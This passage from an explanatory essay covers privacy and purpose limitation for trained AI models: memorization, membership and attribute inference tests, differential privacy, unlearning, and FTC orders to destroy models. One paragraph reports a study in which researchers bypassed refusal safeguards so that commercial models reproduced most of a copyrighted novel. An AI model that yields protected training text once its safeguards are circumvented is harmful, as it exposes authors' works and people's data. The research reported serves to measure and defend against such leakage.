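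A model can sometimes memorize and repeat details about someone in its training data, but for most users the stored log is the more immediate danger. Advertisers' systems, courts and police all used the conversations themselves rather than a model trained on them. Training matters mainly because it gives companies a reason to keep the logs. Under its terms, Anthropic keeps them for five years if it can use them for training and for 30 days otherwise.

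## Purpose limits inside a trained model

A company can delete every chat log it used for training and still keep the model it built from them. A promise to use the logs only to answer customers' questions does not automatically apply to the model.

Purpose limits are hard to apply inside a trained model, partly because of how training works. Software feeds the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and slightly adjusts a huge number of parameters to improve the prediction. The next text changes many of the same parameters. After billions of adjustments, each record's influence is spread across the model and mixed with that of other records. The model therefore has no customer row that an administrator could delete or label "billing only", as they could in a database.

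A trained model is also easy to reuse, because it is a file of numbers that a company can copy, sell or fine-tune (train further for a new task). It works on people who were never in the training data, as the Rwandan wealth model did.

### Recovering training text

A model has memorized a text if someone can recover that text from the model. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) recounts earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that queries could bring out training text word for word, including personal information.

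*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recover whole books from four commercial models that companies have since replaced. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, producing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel. The other two models had safeguards against such requests. After the researchers bypassed these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the novel and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

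These are extreme cases. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. Repetition in the training data makes memorization much more likely, and a famous novel probably appears there many times, while a customer's complaint about a bill may appear only once. The results don't show how often someone could extract a chat log, but they show that a model can refuse to repeat a text and still contain it.

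### Testing whether a record was used

Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their data could try a membership test, which estimates whether a record was in the training set. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. They also assign high probabilities to any ordinary sentence, so the better tests compare the model with reference models trained with and without the record.

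*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest membership inference tests to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Those models were tiny by current standards, and hardly anyone outside a large AI company could afford to train the reference copies needed to test a leading model this way.

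Fine-tuned models can reveal more, because they train on a smaller set of records. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a test based on the tokens a model is least confident about. A model that predicts these tokens unusually well was probably trained on the text. The test had an AUC of 0.74 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on clinical notes. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 1% of records outside the training set, it found 12.4% of the training records, more than twice as many as the next-best method.

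Suppose a regulator applies that test to 10,000 customer records, and a company trained a model on 100 of them. The test would correctly flag about 12 records and wrongly flag 99, so only about 11% of the flags would be right. If the company had trained on half the records, about 93% of the flags would be right. The test could help prove that a company trained on a large part of a database, but it is poor evidence about one person. It also misses almost 88% of the records used, so a negative result does not prove that a company left a record out.

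### Inferring traits from ordinary writing

A language model can also reveal things about people whose data it never trained on. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formally describes a typical experiment, in which researchers give a model someone's text, ask for a list of traits, and count the correct answers.

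*InferPriv* (2026) applies the idea to messages that an AI assistant sends for its user. A second model sees one message and gets three guesses at a private fact about the user. It doesn't see the assistant's stored memories of the user or a list of possible answers, and it gets no credit for repeating what the message openly requests. For example, if the message asks for a particular meal, the model has to guess the reason, such as an illness or a religion.

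This resembles what lenders do with call records but takes much less work. A lender needs labeled customers and a model built for one outcome, whereas anyone can paste an email into a chatbot and ask. Research has been slow to address this risk. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models examined indirect inference, and much of that concerned older techniques.

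### Controls before and during training

A model cannot memorize a record that was never in its training data, so filtering that data is the most direct control. Filtering works well for an entire source. A phone company, for example, can keep its call records out of the training set. Removing personal details from free text is harder. Software can find phone numbers easily but may miss a phrase such as "the only vet in our village".

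The Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the Purpose Limitation in the Generative AI Lifecycle* (2024) argues that leaks of personal information are impossible because developers remove it before training. That would be true only if their filters caught all of it. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2024), asked for evidence on technical safeguards for models trained on web data. It received theoretical and proof-of-concept suggestions, but too little verifiable evidence to judge how well the safeguards work.

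A company can also label its data with permitted purposes and have software enforce the labels. When a program copies the data or combines it with something else, the label goes with it, and the system blocks any step the label does not allow. Meta has publicly described such a system, which it calls Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Employees of three large companies presented the general approach in *Automating Purpose Limitation with Meta, Microsoft, and LinkedIn* (2025), an IAPP session for privacy professionals.

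An automatic block is harder to ignore than the preprinted form that Sacramento police sent to their utility. But the company writes the labels and can change them, and a label as broad as "improve our services" would allow almost any training. The label also has to carry over to the finished model. Software can attach it to the model's file and control who opens that file, but it cannot easily detect what a general-purpose model is being used for in each conversation. Even so, these records are valuable because they show which models a company trained on which data. Without them, the company could not reliably carry out an order to delete the models trained on particular data.

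Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. During training, software caps the size of each record's adjustment and adds random noise. To define the guarantee, compare two training sets that are identical except for one record. For any result that an observer might see:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two sets swapped. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which the next table omits. The table shows the most any observer could learn from the model, whatever test they used.

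| ε | Largest change in probability | Certainty that a record was used, starting from 50% | Share of used records a test can find while wrongly flagging 1% of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The test for the clinical notes found 12.4% of the training records at that false-flag rate, which would have been impossible with an ε of 1. An ε of 8 guarantees almost no protection, although real tests may find far fewer records than the theoretical maximum.

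The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a utility protects each day's electricity readings at an ε of 0.1, a household with 80 days in the training set has a combined ε of up to 8. To keep the household's ε at 0.1, the utility would have to treat all of its readings as one record, which requires more noise.

The noise added by differential privacy also makes models less accurate, especially on rare cases. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy from the start, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from several years earlier. Differential privacy is therefore practical for some models, but a company competing to build the most capable one has a strong reason to avoid it.

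### Removing data after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Engineers typically train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers but still performs well on everything else. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch.

A model may still contain information that it no longer gives in its answers. Researchers test for this by fine-tuning the model on some of the removed facts and asking about the others. If it answers correctly, the other facts must have survived in its parameters, because the new training did not include them. These experiments have recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge. In other tests, compressing the model by storing its parameters less precisely was enough to bring knowledge back.

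*Position: Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) cites doubts raised in several papers about whether unlearning can achieve its goals, particularly in generative models, but recommends improving the technique rather than abandoning it. Unlearning may be good enough to stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address in ordinary use, but a regulator should not accept it as proof that the address is gone from the model.

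Retraining from scratch without a record removes its influence, if the company also deletes the old model and its copies. The ICO describes retraining as extremely expensive and slow, and gives this as a reason people probably could not withdraw consent in practice. A company can reduce the cost by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers, so that deleting a record means retraining only one of them. It has to plan this in advance, and splitting the data can reduce accuracy.

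Even completely removing the data of a person who withdrew has little effect on what a model can infer about them, because the model learned the relevant patterns from everyone else's data.

### Orders to destroy models

US regulators have sometimes avoided the problem of removing individual records by ordering companies to destroy entire models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any algorithms or equations derived even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

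The best-documented case concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and developed face-recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in January 2021, required it to destroy:

- photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days
- numerical descriptions of faces made without users' express consent, within 90 days
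- any models or algorithms built "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, also within 90 days

The phrase "in whole or in part" meant that Everalbum could not keep a model by arguing that most of its training data came from elsewhere. It also meant the FTC did not have to measure how much the users' photos had influenced each model.

The company confirmed each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order also allowed the FTC to request further reports, inspect records and interview willing employees. After a privacy group commented, the agency promised to publish the company's compliance report, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

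Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021, before it filed the report. The report's only information about deletion is that the company had submitted the required statements on time. The company also said that the face-recognition technology it was selling had not been trained on data from the app. The oath has some force because a false statement could lead to prosecution. But the public still has to rely on the company's word, and membership tests are too weak to show whether an individual photo was used in training.

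In March 2022, a settlement with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo applied the same remedy to a weight-management app for children. The FTC said the companies had to destroy personal information collected without proper parental notice and consent, unless they had since obtained that consent. They also had to destroy the models built on children's data and confirm under oath within 90 days that they had done so. They paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department. Later orders against the doorbell-camera company Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast also covered algorithms or other products made from wrongly used data.

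The agency now seems less willing to use the remedy. Its March 2026 settlement with OkCupid over users' photos did not require any deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions are seen as "the more extreme measures", although he did not rule them out. Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that in December 2025 the agency also canceled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation.

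Clarifai, the AI company that had received the photos, deleted them anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted three million photos. It later told a member of Congress who had criticized the settlement that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and political pressure may have prompted the deletion. Clarifai had received the photos 12 years earlier, and it did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

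None of these cases involved a large general-purpose model. Taken literally, the Everalbum wording would require a company to destroy such a model over a single wrongly used record, and regulators and courts would probably hesitate to order that. The company's customers may also have built their own products on the model or downloaded copies of it. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), a law review article, compares these orders to product recalls and argues that they often fall short because so many organizations control parts of an AI system.

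A narrower order could require the company to retrain without the data by a fixed date and withdraw the old version. This would be more realistic for companies that replace their models every few months anyway, but the wrongly trained model would stay in use until that date.

### Attaching the purpose to the model

The FTC's orders apply after a company has broken the rules. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, want to restrict a model's uses from the start, even if it was trained lawfully. Mühlhoff is a philosopher and Ruschemeier a legal scholar. They propose two rules:

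1. People may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected.
2. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and must keep to that purpose.

In their example, psychiatric patients let a university hospital use anonymized recordings of their voices for research. The hospital trains a model that detects depression from speech, then sells it to an insurer, which runs it on calls from applicants. The GDPR applies when the insurer analyzes an applicant's voice, but applicants may have to consent if they want insurance. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict its sale.

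Privacy technology can therefore weaken purpose limits. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that a model can count as anonymous if engineers trained it with techniques such as differential privacy. By protecting its patients' recordings this well, the hospital would free the model from the purpose for which the patients volunteered. Anonymized datasets raise the same problem, which is why the second rule covers them too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists anonymization as one of the few options for Indian companies that want to train on customer data without new consent.

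Enforcing the rules would require developers to assess a model's possible uses, including unintended ones, before training it. If any use were high-risk, the developers would have to register the model in a public database. A regulator could also require them to keep the model on their own servers and let others use it only through a controlled connection. This would make it possible to cut off a customer who used the model for another purpose.

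Private contracts already offer a precedent. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposed a license under which someone who obtains data for research may reuse a model trained on it, and the model's output, only for research. A contract binds only those who agree to it, but the proposed law would also bind anyone who got the model later.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote their article before lawmakers published the final text of the EU's AI Act. After it became law, they said in a talk, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff, 2025), that the Act still left this kind of reuse unregulated.

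The proposal is unclear about how closely a new use must match the old one. The first rule allows only the original purposes, but the article elsewhere allows "compatible" ones. It also criticizes the GDPR's compatibility test as insubstantial because companies apply it to themselves. If the new rule used that test, it would have the same weakness.

### A demand forecast that finds empty homes

Suppose a European utility trains a model on hourly meter readings from 500,000 homes to forecast how much electricity each home will use the next day. The utility adds up the forecasts to decide how much power to buy. The forecasts rise and fall during the day for homes where people cook and do laundry, but stay low and almost flat for an empty home with only a refrigerator running. The model produces these different forecasts even though nobody labeled the empty homes in its training data.

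Three years later, the city wants to tax vacant housing. An analyst at the utility sorts the forecasts and sends the city a list of the 5,000 homes whose predicted electricity use varies least. The utility does not have to retrain the model or collect new data to do this. The list might also include the homes of people who are in the hospital or who use very little electricity.

Most of the technical controls would not prevent this. Differential privacy can hide whether a particular home was in the training set, but the model still learns what an empty home looks like. Unlearning one household's readings, or retraining without them, would hardly change the forecasts. A purpose label could stop the analyst if it carried over from the readings to the forecasts and the utility didn't rewrite it.

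The GDPR already covers this case, because sorting customers' forecasts to find vacant homes uses their personal data for a new purpose. Without consent or a law authorizing the search, the utility would have to show that this purpose is compatible with supplying electricity, which would be difficult. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal therefore adds little as long as the utility doesn't share the model.

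It matters more if the utility sells the model to another city's tax office, which gets meter readings for its own residents. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The second city would still need a legal basis for using its residents' readings, but regulators and residents there would have to discover and challenge the practice. Under the proposal, the sale itself would be illegal, because the first utility's customers supplied their readings for a different purpose.

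But the second city may not need the model. It could list every home whose monthly consumption is below a certain level, much as Belgian welfare agencies use thresholds to find suspicious consumption. A purpose limit on the model would not stop that, so the readings need their own limit. The first utility could also avoid much of the risk by training its model to forecast demand for whole neighborhoods. The model would then produce no forecasts for individual homes, which would make it much less useful to a tax office.

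### Models with no single purpose

A demand forecast has an obvious purpose that a regulator can write down, but a general-purpose model does not. The Center for Data Innovation argues that such a model's uses are, by definition, unknown in advance. It wants regulators to accept "training a large language model" as a sufficient purpose and to apply purpose limitation only when someone fine-tunes or deploys the model for a particular task. For example, an online store that trains a model on its own customer chats knows what it wants the model to do and can tell its customers.

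Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's first rule, a company could hardly train a general-purpose model on chat logs, because users wrote the messages to get answers. This is a serious objection to the rule. Financial companies also told the ICO that fixing purposes during development could rule out beneficial uses nobody had thought of.

The ICO kept its position that the purposes of both training and deployment must be explicit and specific. It treats developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, so a company cannot use one to justify the other. Twelve of the 16 respondents to its survey broadly agreed with its analysis. This is weak evidence of wider support, because the largest group in the consultation was the creative industries, which have their own dispute with AI companies over training data.

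Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that a model with many possible uses needs more supervision because nobody can predict where it will be used. If regulators wait until deployment, they have little control over a model that anyone can download. The Center is right that many harms occur only when someone applies a model to a person, but the extraction experiments show that a model can reproduce its training text without being fine-tuned for any new task.

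A workable compromise would be to list forbidden uses instead of permitted ones. A developer cannot name everything a general-purpose model is for, but it can rule out using the model to infer job applicants' illnesses or to find undocumented immigrants from their utility records. This would protect people less than Germany's toll law, which forbids everything it does not list, because any harmful use the developer failed to foresee would remain allowed. It would also be hard to enforce once people could run the model on their own computers. For specialized models such as the demand forecast, regulators could still require a list of permitted uses.
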